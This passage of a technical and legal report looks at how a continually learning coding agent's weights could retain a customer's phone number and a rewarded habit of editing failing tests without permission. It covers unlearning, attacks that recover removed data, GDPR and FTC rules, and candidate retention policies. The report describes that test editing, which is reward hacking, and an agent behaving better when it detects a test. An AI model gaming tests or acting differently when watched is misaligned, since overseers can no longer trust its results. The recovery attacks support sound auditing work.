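When asked about removed authors, the models seldom refused to answer and usually made something up. One question was about the early life of Raven Marais, an author whose father was a lawyer and mother a zoologist. After NPO, Qwen described a childhood between town and country, with no mention of the parents. With search, it described another author's upbringing in Harare. With both channels, it placed Marais in Bangkok. The first answer still had a word-overlap F1 of 22.5, so an F1 of about 20 doesn't mean a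 fifth of the facts survived.

A model that had never heard of Marais might also guess, so a fabricated answer doesn't prove that removal failed. Lin and colleagues describe a reference agent built without the removed facts, which could settle whether it did, but their tables of results don't include it. In the example company, if the agent confidently gives another number in place of 555-0142, somebody may also call a stranger about C-88's bill.

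### Looking for what is left

An auditor who asks for the number and doesn't get it has run an **extraction** test, which is the easiest kind to pass. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest demonstration. Hu, Tian and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model on 6,400 questions and answers about them. They then removed some of the records by five methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, and tried to recover them.

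The attack picks the least probable next token that fits the expected format, such as letters and digits for a postcode, whereas normal decoding picks the most probable token. After gradient ascent combined with a KL penalty, the model usually answered direct questions with nonsense that contained no postcode, but the attack recovered up to 97% of the removed postcodes.

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose the next digit of C-88's number is 4. A model that was never trained on the number gives every digit a probability of about 0.1. Gradient ascent pushes the probability of 4 down to 0.0001 and leaves the other nine digits at about 0.11. The model will now almost never output 4, but anyone who can see the probabilities can identify it as the missing digit because its probability is so much lower than the rest. The attacker needs the probabilities, the question and the format,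 but not the answer. Hu and colleagues describe their attack as simple and far from optimal, so a better one might exceed 97%.

Membership inference can miss the same fault if the auditor checks only one direction. The usual version compares the model's loss on removed records with its loss on similar records that never entered training, and gives the probability that a random removed record has the lower loss. A result near 1 means the model still retains the removed records, and 0.5 means the losses don't distinguish the two groups. A result near 0 is also a failure, because unusually high losses identify the removed records just as well. Xu, Du and colleagues describe a comparison of methods on TOFU in which counting this as a failure changed the ranking. A form of gradient ascent strongly suppressed the removed facts but ended up far from the reference, and it ranked well only when the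 comparison left out privacy.

**Relearning** tests whether a little training brings the removed data back. Xu, Yue and colleagues (*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, 2025) used six methods to remove paper abstracts and code from a 6-billion-weight model. With gradient ascent and a KL penalty, accuracy on the removed texts fell from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. One round of fine-tuning on those texts brought it back to about 77%. The model's internal representations had stayed largely intact. Small changes near the output can lower the scores while leaving most of what the model learned in place.

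This experiment makes recovery easier by giving the attacker the removed texts. Any model improves on texts it trains on, and Xu, Yue and colleagues define recovery by comparison with the original model, not with one that had never seen the texts, so the recovery could be ordinary learning. But training on retained texts of the same kind, or even on unrelated texts, also restored accuracy, though more slowly. That result is harder to explain unless the model still held some of the removed information.

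They classify forgetting by whether it can be reversed and whether it damages the model's other abilities. In many runs, the forgetting was reversible and did little damage. When they sent one removal request after another, some models collapsed on all tasks, then recovered fully after relearning. Clever prompts, examples in the prompt and quantization all failed to bring the data back in those models, so an auditor who had tried only these methods would have concluded that the data was gone.

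**Quantization**, which stores weights with fewer digits to save space, can undo unlearning because unlearning may change each weight only slightly. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.47 and the company then rounds its weights to the nearest quarter, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. Earlier work, which both studies cite, recovered general knowledge this way. But Hu and colleagues found that quantization recovered little of their private records while reversed decoding recovered a lot, so testing with one attack can't safely replace testing with the others.

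### Methods that resist recovery

Some researchers have responded by including the attack in the training. LAU, a method that Xu, Du and colleagues review, has one step that searches for changes to the model's internal signals that bring the removed knowledge back, and another that trains the model to withstand them. This takes more computation, and resistance to one kind of attack may not extend to others.

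PISCES, another method in their review, looks for the directions in the weights that represent a concept and edits them. Its developers report that its edits are more specific and harder to reverse by relearning than those of the methods they compared it with. PISCES depends on finding directions that isolate the concept, which seems more likely to work for a broad topic than for one customer's phone number. It also doesn't edit the network's attention layers.

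Xu, Yue and colleagues themselves found one case in which the removed data didn't come back and the model otherwise still worked. They call the removal "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to be cautious, because a better attack could still recover the data. GiRPO hasn't yet been tested this way. Shi and Wang leave both recovery by fine-tuning and membership inference for trajectories to future work.

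### A test protocol for session 117

This proposed protocol combines these tests, and its numbers are illustrations. It covers the phone number and the habit separately because they need different evidence. The company should first check that the request really comes from C-88. Xu, Du and colleagues warn that an attacker can use prepared removal requests to damage a model or strip out its refusals.

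Before removing anything, the company needs planted records, ideally added before the first update. It invents 200 phone numbers, places 100 in billing logs that the agent reads during training, and keeps the other 100 out. It then compares C-88's number and the trained group with the group it kept out. If the model shows no difference between them, there is nothing to remove, and the company should leave the number alone, because gradient ascent would create the dip in probability that Hu and colleagues' attack detects. No difference is the likely result here, because reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score stores few facts.

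**The phone number.** If the number did leave a trace, the company removes it together with the 100 planted numbers and runs these tests:

1. Search the external store for the digits, including summaries, older revisions and the search index.
2. Ask the complete agent for the number 300 times in different ways, with its memory and tools connected. If each attempt had a 1% chance of revealing it, 300 attempts would all miss only about 5% of the time.
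3. Rank the true number among 10,000 random ones by the probability the model gives it. A place near the top means that the model remembers, and a place near the bottom means that the removal left a dip. One number can land at either end by chance, so the pattern across the 100 planted numbers matters more.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 50 of the removed planted numbers. If the other 50 rise in the ranking compared with the numbers that never entered training, the removal was reversible. The copy never trained on those 50 after the removal, so it can't simply have relearned them.
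5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on a quantized copy, if the company serves one.

**The habit.** Here the company can use the checkpoint from before day 1 as a stand-in for the retrained reference. That checkpoint has never been rewarded for session 117, but it also lacks everything else the agent has learned since. Both models attempt 1,000 repairs in which a test fails and the cause is hard to find. The tasks should come from different projects, and a hidden copy of each test should show whether the repair is genuine. The company compares the files before and after each run to count how often each model changes a test without permission. If the old checkpoint does so in 2% of runs, a difference of less than about 1.2 percentage points between the models could be chance.

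The company also has to check that the agent still changes a test when a developer asks and still completes ordinary repairs. Gradient ascent would have passed an evaluation that counted only bad behaviour, because it left the agent unable to do anything, including cheat. Finally, the company gives copies of the cleaned model and the old checkpoint the same short round of training with the old, faulty scoring procedure. If the cleaned model starts editing tests much sooner than the old checkpoint does, the habit was still there.

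Both sets of tests need repeating after later updates, for example one, seven and thirty nights later, because training on unrelated material can make a memorized detail easier to extract. Xu, Du and colleagues add a rule that any auditor should adopt: a pass covers only the channels, attacks and times tested, and leaving out a component that failed can't turn the result into a pass. The test logs and retrained copies may contain the phone number, so they need deletion dates too.

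If the company removes the episode and finishes the first round of tests before day 91, it can still retrain the model if a test fails. The thirty-night check would come too late for that unless the company removes the episode almost at once.

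## What the law and providers' terms require

Customer C-88's request on day 60 may also be a legal claim. Suppose the example company serves people in the European Union, so that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to it. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5, a company may keep data that identify a person only for as long as its purpose for the data requires. The regulation sets no number of days, so the company chose the 90-day rule itself and must be able to justify it.

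Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay" if, for example, the company no longer needs it, they have withdrawn the consent the company relied on, they have successfully objected to its use, or the company has used it unlawfully. There are exceptions, such as for data needed for legal claims. The company normally has one month to respond. For C-88, that month ends around day 90, just before the retention job deletes the trajectory. The GDPR allows two more months for complex requests, but by then the company could no longer retrain without session 117.

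Both articles cover only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Line m-0117 in the external store is personal data if 555-0142 is a particular person's number. European authorities have disagreed about whether weights trained on such data can be personal data too.

### When weights count as personal data

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which national authorities are expected to follow closely when they investigate a model.

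The EDPB does not regard a model as anonymous if its developer built it to supply personal data about the people in its training data. One of the EDPB's examples is a model meant to answer questions about a specific person with data from its training. TMEM's adapter fits that description if the agent's notes include the phone number, so the operator of such an adapter does not need to run extraction tests to find out whether the GDPR applies.

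The example company's nightly model isn't built to recall people. For models like this, the EDPB says that personal data may still be "absorbed" in the weights. It accepts a claim of anonymity only if two probabilities are insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. the probability that somebody extracts personal data directly from the model;
2. the probability that somebody obtains such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident.

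Both take into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Those means depend on how unusual the data are, who can access the model, what else those people know, and how much time and money they would need. An internal model that only employees can use may therefore need less testing than a public one, though the company must also consider leaks.

Because the standard must be met for "every person", a model that reveals one customer's phone number fails it, even if its average over 18,000 sessions is good. An output filter that blocks phone numbers reduces only the second probability, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. The EDPB treats passing an attack test as evidence only that the model resists that attack.

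Pass-or-fail reinforcement learning probably left no recoverable trace of 555-0142, so the company may well meet the standard for that number, but it still has to prove that it does. If an authority can't confirm from the company's documents that its measures worked, the authority may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB would like those documents to include what the company did at each stage to keep personal data out, who tested the model, when and how they tested it, and what they found. A lineage record with the filter version used on session 117 would supply part of this.

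### The Hamburg view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) took the opposite position, that a language model stores no personal data. It argued that because models split text into tokens, the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the full name is not stored anywhere in the model. On this argument, the weights record only that "ller" often follows "Mü" in German, which reveals nothing about a woman called Mia Müller.

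The Court of Justice of the European Union has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. In Hamburg's reading, each of these, unlike tokens and the relations between them, points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one.

The obvious objection is that attackers can extract training data from a model. Hamburg replies that the court counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. An attacker needs expertise, and also needs the original training data to tell a memorized fact from an invented one. Some attacks might also break German criminal law. Researchers had reported an attack that cost only 200 dollars, but Hamburg points out that this covered 25 million queries, not the experts' time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

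If Hamburg is right, C-88 can demand erasure of the agent's inputs and outputs but has no claim over its weights. The company would still need a legal basis for training on session 117 and would have to respect C-88's rights during training. A breach during training would not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The token argument works for a common surname but not for a phone number. No rule of language makes 0142 follow 555 after the words "billing contact for C-88", so a model that gives those digits a high probability learned the connection from a record about that customer. Xu, Hong and colleagues trained an adapter that reproduced every number in their phone book, which can hardly be called a pattern of German or English. The EDPB notes that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

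The point about effort is also weaker here. The company has the training data to check an answer against until day 91, and C-88 already knows the number. Either could ask the agent a few hundred questions to find out whether it reveals the number.

The law firm VISCHER (2024) proposed a test between the two positions. It treats the prompt as the key that identifies a person, so whether a model holds personal data depends on which prompts are reasonably likely in each application. A billing agent will certainly be asked about billing contacts, while a recipe chatbot probably won't.

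The Hamburg paper describes itself as a contribution to a debate, which has since moved towards the EDPB's position. The *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025), from Germany's federal data protection authority (BfDI), starts from the EDPB's statement that models may contain personal data. A company that relies on the Hamburg view alone is taking a considerable risk.

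More recent developments make the answer depend on who holds the weights. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that, under both the Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* and the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation, the same data may be personal for one organization but not for an independent recipient with no reasonably likely way to identify anyone. The example company's customer table links 555-0142 to C-88, so the digits are personal data for the company. They might not be for a partner who received only the weights, although a phone number is easier to trace than most identifiers because anyone can dial it.

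### What an authority can order

If an authority finds that the company had no legal basis for training on the billing log, it can fine the company, restrict the processing for a time, or order the company to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If partial erasure isn't possible, the EDPB says the authority may order erasure of the whole dataset or of the model itself. Any order must be proportionate, which depends on the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. The authority may also consider whether the company could remedy the breach by retraining the model.

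This gives the company a legal reason to preserve its ability to retrain. If it can rerun its updates without session 117, it can offer the authority a less drastic remedy than deleting the model. Without the log and the batches, it can offer only unlearning.

The EDPB also addresses how unlawful training affects a model's later use. If the model still holds personal data and the same company keeps using it, the earlier breach counts against the company when an authority judges that use. If another company deploys the model, that company should have checked where the data came from and whether a court or authority had already found a breach. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous before deployment, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach doesn't make its use unlawful.

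That last possibility is hard to apply to an agent that learns every night. The EDPB divides a model's life into development, followed by deployment, but the example company returns to development each night with data it collected during the day. Proving that checkpoint c-030 is anonymous would not show that c-031 is too.

Some of the precautions described earlier also help to make the training lawful in the first place. A company that trains without consent usually relies on **legitimate interest**, a legal basis with three conditions: the company must have a real and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. When that last balance seems to go against a company, the EDPB lists measures that might tip it back:

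- replacing names and contact details with invented ones;
- waiting for a reasonable period between collecting data and training on them, so that people have time to object;
- offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts;
- accepting erasure requests even when Article 17 doesn't require it;
- letting people report what a model has revealed about them, so that the company can reproduce the fault and try unlearning.

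The EDPB doesn't specify a length for the waiting period, so a company can't assume that 30 days is enough. It also warns that measures the GDPR already requires don't count in the company's favor in the balancing test.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) traces the clause on AI through the Council, which represents the member states. The Commission's draft Article 88c said that a company may process personal data for legitimate interests where this is necessary to develop or operate an AI system or model. In May 2026 the Council's Presidency moved the idea from the binding articles to a recital, which only helps to interpret them. In September the next Presidency returned it to the articles as Article 88 bis.

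The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Two days later, the Austrian privacy group noyb called it "digital expropriation" (*AI*, 2026). The group argues that the clause would automatically make nearly all use of personal data in the context of AI lawful, and that its safeguards only repeat existing duties. European Law Blog's analysis of the 2 October text does not go as far. It found the three conditions formally intact, but raised the concern that lawmakers would decide much of the first condition in advance for a whole technology, and that this could influence the other two.

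For live agents, the important word in the clause is "operation". European Law Blog points out that it covers users' prompts and other inputs, including any data about third parties in them, such as the line in the billing log. The Council's text also contains an exception for sensitive data, such as health records, but that exception does not cover data that a system acquires while in use. Article 88 bis has no such limit.

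The amendment would make it easier to justify training on session 117, but it concerns the legal basis for processing and wouldn't repeal the right to erasure. According to noyb, it expressly mentions the right to object, so C-88 could still object. The Council would also keep the current definition of personal data, according to Lewis Silkin, which leaves the dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB unresolved.

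None of this is law yet, so a retention rule still has to satisfy the current GDPR. After the Council's vote, Cybernews' *AI companies could gain wider access to Europeans’ personal data* reported that the European Parliament still had to adopt a position and then negotiate with the Council. A draft report by two parliamentary committees would largely preserve the safeguards on people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

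### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has made companies destroy models without first checking what their weights contained.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent, and that it had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. The 2021 settlement required the company to delete those people's photos and videos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' data.

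The 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo applied the same remedy to a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The companies had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from them, and pay a $1.5 million penalty. In 2023 the FTC obtained a similar order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops. The FTC's settlement with Amazon that year, over the Alexa voice assistant, barred the company from creating or improving its models with voice recordings that customers had asked it to delete.

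Everalbum showed compliance by giving the FTC a written statement that it had deleted the material. The company had to destroy the entire model, so nobody had to verify that the model had unlearned specific data. But the regulator still depends on the company to find every copy of the model and every model derived from it.

If the FTC imposed the wording of its Everalbum order on the example company because of session 117, the company would have to delete every checkpoint from the first update onwards, even if no test could find the phone number in any of them. It is less clear whether the order would cover a new model trained only on text generated by one of those checkpoints. These orders are settlements that bind only the companies that signed them, so they don't establish a general duty to destroy models after each deletion request.

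The Everalbum case suggests that the FTC could argue the example company is deceiving customers if it tells them that it deletes everything from a session after 90 days but keeps using weights trained on that session. The company should say which copies expire and what happens to the weights.

### What providers promise

Many companies don't train their own agent and instead depend on a provider's terms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all distinguish between users whose sessions may enter training and users whose sessions may not. The table gives the terms for individual users as they stood in late 2025:

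| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on sessions | If the user's setting allows it | By default, unless the user opts out | Possible when Privacy Mode is off |
| Retention | Up to five years with training allowed, otherwise normally 30 days | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | After account deletion, backups may last up to 30 days |
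| Effect of deletion or opting out | Stops future training on the data; finished models and training already under way keep them | An opt-out applies to new chats | Future training leaves deleted data out; Cursor doesn't immediately retrain existing models |

Anthropic and OpenAI had different terms for business customers, whose data they didn't train on by default. All of these terms can change, and Cursor's need to be checked again because the company changed owners in August 2026. An auditor should save a copy of the terms that applied on the day of each session.

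If the developer in session 117 had used a personal Claude account with training allowed, the provider could have kept the session for up to five years, compared with 90 days in the company's own store. The developer's setting would also have applied to C-88's phone number. C-88 has no account with the provider, and so no setting to change, and would have to rely on the developer to delete the session or on rights under laws such as the GDPR.

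Anthropic and Cursor both stated in their terms that deleting data doesn't undo training already done on it. With a live training loop as fast as the one Cursor described for Composer, a session could be used to train a new checkpoint within hours, before the user had thought of deleting it. The promise to leave deleted data out of future training also doesn't remove its influence from future models. A provider can start its next model from the weights of the last one, and the new model then inherits whatever the old one learned, even if the deleted session is never used in training again.

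### Why the habit falls outside these rules

The GDPR covers information about people. The habit of editing tests is not information about C-88, the developer or anyone else, so nobody can request its erasure under Article 17, and the storage limitation principle sets no deadline for removing it. A model can therefore meet the EDPB's standard for anonymity and still edit tests whenever a repair is difficult.

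The FTC's orders to destroy models depend on how a company obtained or used its data. Such an order would remove a model's habits only as a side effect. If the company had the right to train on session 117, the model's habit gives the FTC no reason to order it destroyed. The providers' terms on training and deletion cover users' content, and a tendency the model picked up from a badly scored session is not content that a user can select and delete.

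So the company can answer C-88 correctly and on time, delete the trajectory, prove that the phone number can't be recovered, and still serve an agent that edits tests. It has to check for that habit only if its own rules require it.

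## Choosing a retention rule for weight updates

The phone number and the test-editing habit need different treatment, and a rule that deals with one may do nothing about the other. The example company could adopt any of these five rules:

1. Under a text-only rule, the company never trains on its agent's own episodes and keeps all memory as text.
2. Under a permanence rule, it trains only on material that it could keep for good.
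3. Under an expiry rule, weights derived from an episode expire when the episode does.
4. Under a removal rule, it removes an episode from the weights on request, by unlearning that passes a stated test.
5. Under a behaviour rule, an unwanted trait may not persist, whatever episode it came from.

The text-only rule has published support. The other four were devised for this comparison, although each resembles something researchers or regulators have suggested.

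### Keeping all memory in text

*angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes close to the text-only rule. It recommends that agents learn as much as possible through text and as little as possible through weights, and that people be able to edit memories and roll back updates. It would still allow some learning in weights, because some memories will be stored more efficiently there. But it argues that an early choice of text could last, since developers will build tools around readable memories and then find it hard to switch. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from the same series, adds that safety training currently has the advantage of coming last, which it loses if an agent keeps learning after deployment.

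Letta, a company that builds agents with lasting text memory, argues on more practical grounds for storing what an agent learns as text. People can read the memory, compare two versions of it and restore the earlier one. They can also move it to a new model, while a weight update normally works only with the model it was made for. With text memory, a provider with millions of users can avoid both training a separate model for each user and mixing users' private experience in shared weights.

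Letta is too optimistic in calling forgetting trivial on the grounds that an operator can just delete the text. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, describe a test in which software blocked a withdrawn company policy, but the notes that the agent had derived from it still affected decisions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds that constantly inserting and removing notes can make an agent worse at earlier tasks even when its weights never change.

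Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, tested how much an agent can learn without any fine-tuning of its language model. Their research agent stores each finished task as a case, which consists of the task, the plan and whether it succeeded. For a new task it retrieves similar cases and puts them in the prompt. If s is the task, M the stored cases, c one of them and a an action, the agent's behaviour is:

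π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here μ is the probability of retrieving case c, and p is the probability that the language model takes action a after reading c. p stays fixed, but each new case can change π.

Across seven sets of questions, Memento's average F1 was 66.6, compared with 51.8 for the best competitor trained by reinforcement learning. But Memento ran on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, while the competitor was a 7-billion-weight model, so the gap doesn't show that storing experience as text works better than training on it. With the stored cases switched off, Memento scored 59.9, so the cases added 6.7 points. They added less in an experiment with five rounds of learning, where accuracy in the last round was 85.4% with the better of two case memories and 84.5% with none. The agent without cases had also improved by almost six points since the first round.

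The better case memory uses a small neural network, trained on past cases, to choose which cases to retrieve. The language model stays fixed, but the network's weights depend on past episodes, so anyone drafting a text-only rule has to decide whether to ban such a network.

In session 117, Memento would store the test edit as a successful plan. Suppose the model normally edits a failing test 2% of the time, but does so 40% of the time after reading that case. If the system retrieves the case for a tenth of repairs, the overall rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%, or 5.8%. Deleting the case brings the rate back to 2%, unless later test edits have also been stored as successes. An engineer can search for those and delete them too.

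### The reply to text-only memory

Critics of text-only memory reply that it leaves the model's policy unchanged. In Memento's formula, the agent can only do what its fixed model would already do after reading some case. Dorovatas and colleagues object to frozen models for this reason. According to the LessWrong post, the researcher Steven Byrnes goes further and argues that open-ended continual learning is impossible without weight updates.

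*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that developers are wasting their best data. They can train a coding agent on thousands of identical copies of a task, but nobody can rerun a court case or found the same company a thousand times. An agent has to learn such work from the scarce real experience it gets in deployment. The essay also argues that keeping six months of work in a long prompt won't scale, because the prompt keeps growing, and that compressing experience into weights helps a model generalize.

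How much the example company would lose by using only text depends on the work. TMEM and OpenClaw-RL beat text memory only narrowly in their closest comparisons, but MetaClaw's weight updates clearly helped with difficult file tasks where written skills alone had not. The company can measure the loss by running a trained agent and a text-only agent side by side. Even Letta expects developers to distil text memories into weights eventually, mainly for efficiency.

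The text-only rule is by far the easiest to audit. The auditor computes a digital fingerprint of the weights in service and compares it with the original model's. Any training would change the fingerprint. But the check wouldn't reveal that the company had exported the sessions to train next year's model, so the rule has to forbid that as well. The rule also does nothing about bad habits the original model already had.

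### Training only on what could stay for good

Under the permanence rule, the company assumes that nothing it trains into the weights can ever be removed. Before training on a session, it asks whether it would be content to keep the material indefinitely.

Dorovatas and colleagues hope to consolidate only general skills into the core model, which is close to this rule. Lin, Wang and Zhang describe a similar practice for text in Zep Agent Skills, a system that turns records of past work into reusable instructions and scans each proposed instruction for details specific to the original case.

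The phone number in session 117 clearly fails this test. The test edit should fail too, but a privacy filter won't catch it, so somebody has to judge what the agent would learn from the session as well as what the session contains. Any mistake is permanent, because the rule includes no way to correct it later.

Applied strictly, the rule would exclude most of the company's data, because real sessions are full of customers' code that the company may have no right to keep after the contract ends. The company would have to train mainly on invented tasks that teach the same skills. An auditor could look for breaches by planting fake phone numbers in the logs and searching the training files for them. No check before training can rule out the possibility that a customer will later withdraw consent or that a harmless detail will become sensitive.

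### Letting weights expire

Ding and colleagues list five properties that an agent's stored state should preserve. One is "deletion propagation", which means that a deleted record doesn't survive in anything derived from it. Zep's system applies this idea to text by withdrawing an instruction from search when somebody deletes its source. The expiry rule extends the idea to weights and adds an expiry date.

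The example company would have to go back to the original model on day 91 under its current chain of nightly updates. It could instead comply by training adapters and regularly rebuilding them from sessions that haven't expired.

The agent would then lose both the phone number and the habit, along with useful skills that no recent session had taught again. The habit could soon return, because a scoring procedure that rewards test edits will reward them in newer sessions too. If the company broke the rule, the lineage record of an adapter still in service would include an expired session. A dishonest company could leave that session out of the record, so the auditor also needs to be able to rerun the training.

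### Removal on request

Parts of the removal rule already have official support, because the EDPB lists voluntary erasure and unlearning among the measures that can help justify training. The stated test is the difficult part of the rule.

Lin, Wang and Zhang argue that the evidence has to match the claim. One system they review, Reglos, marks a fact as withdrawn and instructs the model not to use it. A test can show that the model complies, but not whether the fact remains in summaries, backups or weights. They recommend checking whether the information is still used, inspecting everything derived from the record, and testing again after new memories are added. Some newer benchmarks also include a control that never had the information.

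They also report that unlearning creates a risk, because an attacker who can query a model both before and after it can identify removed records better than one who can query only the original. If someone saved the example agent's probabilities for thousands of phone numbers on day 60 and repeated the queries the next morning, the number whose probability had changed most would probably be the one that C-88 wanted removed. Hiding the probabilities would help, but one auditing method needs those same differences, so the company would have to give its auditor private access to them.

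The removal rule may require only proof that the model never retained the phone number. It suits the habit poorly, because customers are unlikely to ask for a habit to be removed, and GiRPO reduced exact repetition far more than it changed the agent's strategy. Each request also requires a round of training and testing. A breach would be obvious if the agent revealed the number, but even if the model passes a test, a better attack might still extract it.

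### Testing for the trait

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests limiting how far a deployed model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and re-evaluating it if it drifts further. It also proposes logging what a model learns and separating the parts that learn from the parts that carry safety behaviour. The article acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. The LessWrong post describes a limit that works within a single task. The software would switch from the updated agent to its pre-deployment version whenever their predictions differed by more than a threshold.

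A general measure of drift can miss a small but important change. Suppose an update raises the rate of test edits from 2% to 4% and the share of code comments in a certain style from 50% to 90%. The change in style is about 46 times as large as the change in test edits when measured by KL divergence. The behaviour rule therefore sets a limit on a specific trait, such as the rate of test edits.

With this rule, the company tests for the habit directly and doesn't have to find out which session caused it. The company runs each updated model on the 1,000 difficult repairs from the test protocol and withdraws the update if the model edits tests too often. It should always compare the model's rate of test editing with that of the same original model. If it compared each night's checkpoint with the previous one and allowed a rise of one percentage point, the rate could climb from 2% to 92% in 90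 nights without any checkpoint failing the check.

The behaviour rule does not address the phone number, and it covers only traits that somebody thought to list. The agent might also learn to recognize tests and behave better in them, a possibility the Oxford article raises. Counting test edits in real sessions as well would help detect this.

### Who decides what the agent keeps?

An agent that writes its own training data, as TMEM's agent does, has some control over its future weights. DeChant wanted to forbid agents to edit their memories to prevent a similar kind of control. The agent could even be rewarded for writing a note about how to fool a test.

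Users also influence what is kept, often without knowing it. The Oxford article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from satisfied users. People who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less often, including when it should refuse. In session 117, whether a third party's phone number is kept depends on the developer's satisfaction.

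A separate judge model is a partial solution. It should not share the agent's reward and should preferably have a different base model, or it may approve the same tricks. Lin, Wang and Zhang point out that an outside judge also receives the private data it evaluates, so the company has to apply its retention rule to the judge's logs.

People should make the final decision, but software should first flag every session in which the agent changed a test. A person should then decide whether the developer had asked for the change. Reading a few sessions at random isn't enough, because if 2% of sessions contain an unauthorized test edit, a reviewer who reads 35 sessions a week has only about a 51% chance of seeing one.

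### Keeping the lesson without the record

A bad episode can be worth learning from. If the company corrects the score of session 117 to a failure, training on it teaches the agent not to edit tests. Deleting the session for C-88 would also delete that lesson. Hospitals and airlines change their procedures after an accident without telling every new employee the victim's name, and an agent company could similarly keep the lesson without the identifying details.

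Removing names may not be enough to separate the lesson from the record. Lin, Wang and Zhang describe an experiment called SkillLadder, in which the strongest cleaning removed all the names and other identifying details it targeted from agents' written skills. The skills could still be matched to their sources more often than by chance.

Keeping only a written lesson also has a drawback, because the agent can't check later revisions against old cases. *ESCROW* (2026) tested an agent that revises its written skills using feedback from a production system. Over four rounds of 210 cases each, one version kept previously solved cases to check new revisions and the other didn't. Without those cases, the share of old cases that the agent could solve within a set number of attempts fell from 0.857 to 0.7, because later revisions brought back old failures. Both versions learned about equally well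 from new cases.

The company therefore needs to keep a test as well as a lesson. An engineer can write a small invented project with a similar bug and a failing test, and check that it contains nothing from the customer's code. The lesson, that the agent must not change a test without permission, can go into the prompt as text. The LessWrong post favours text for the updates that matter most to safety, because people can read it, and leaves the rest to ordinary training.

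### A draft rule for the example company

This draft combines parts of all five rules. It is a construction, and its numbers are illustrations.

1. **Scope.** The rule covers all weights that depend on an episode, including adapters, networks that choose which notes to retrieve, and any model trained to imitate another model that the rule covers.
2. **Text first.** Facts about people and projects stay in the external store for at most 90 days. The company trains on episodes only while the trained agent does measurably better than the same agent with text memory alone.
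3. **Separate sessions for training.** The base model never changes. Each day the company runs 50 randomly chosen sessions on it without any adapter and trains only on those. They may retrieve notes only from one another.
4. **Admission.** The company excludes customers who object, replaces personal details, masks tool results and waits 30 days. Software flags every changed test, and a person corrects the score where necessary.
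5. **Expiry.** Once a week, the company trains a new adapter from scratch on sessions that are 30 to 82 days old. It then deletes the previous adapter and all copies.
6. **Deletion.** On request, the company deletes the session, its notes and every training session that used those notes. The next adapter is trained without them. If the agent is revealing personal data, the company switches the adapter off immediately.
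7. **Lineage.** Every adapter has a list of its sessions and their notes. Training stops if any item has no source.
8. **Behaviour.** The company doesn't release an adapter that edits tests without permission in more than 3% of the 1,000 test repairs, or that exceeds the base model's rate by more than 1.2 percentage points.
9. **Lessons.** The company may keep general lessons and invented tasks after the episode expires, once a person has checked them for customer data.
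10. **Responsibility.** A named employee approves the filter, the scoring procedure and the tests, and the agent can't change any of them. An outside auditor may rerun the training of the current adapter.

Clauses 3 and 5 matter most. No adapter influences the sessions used for training, so a session can't influence later ones through the weights. Each adapter also starts from the base model, so leaving out a session gives the same result as never having trained on it, apart from the usual randomness. C-88's request on day 60 would take effect within eight days, and the company wouldn't need unlearning. Session 117 would drop out by day 91 even if nobody asked for its removal.

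The 30-day wait also matters less, because the old sessions came from the same base model that each new adapter starts from and are therefore on-policy when training begins. The auditor can check the training directly, since every session used to train the current adapter is still stored.

Clause 7 guards against losing provenance, a fault that is easy to miss. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) observes that DeChant's principle on deleting memories doesn't discuss the provenance needed to carry it out. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), developers found that their software had silently dropped the sources of lessons when it merged them, so they added an automatic test to prevent this.

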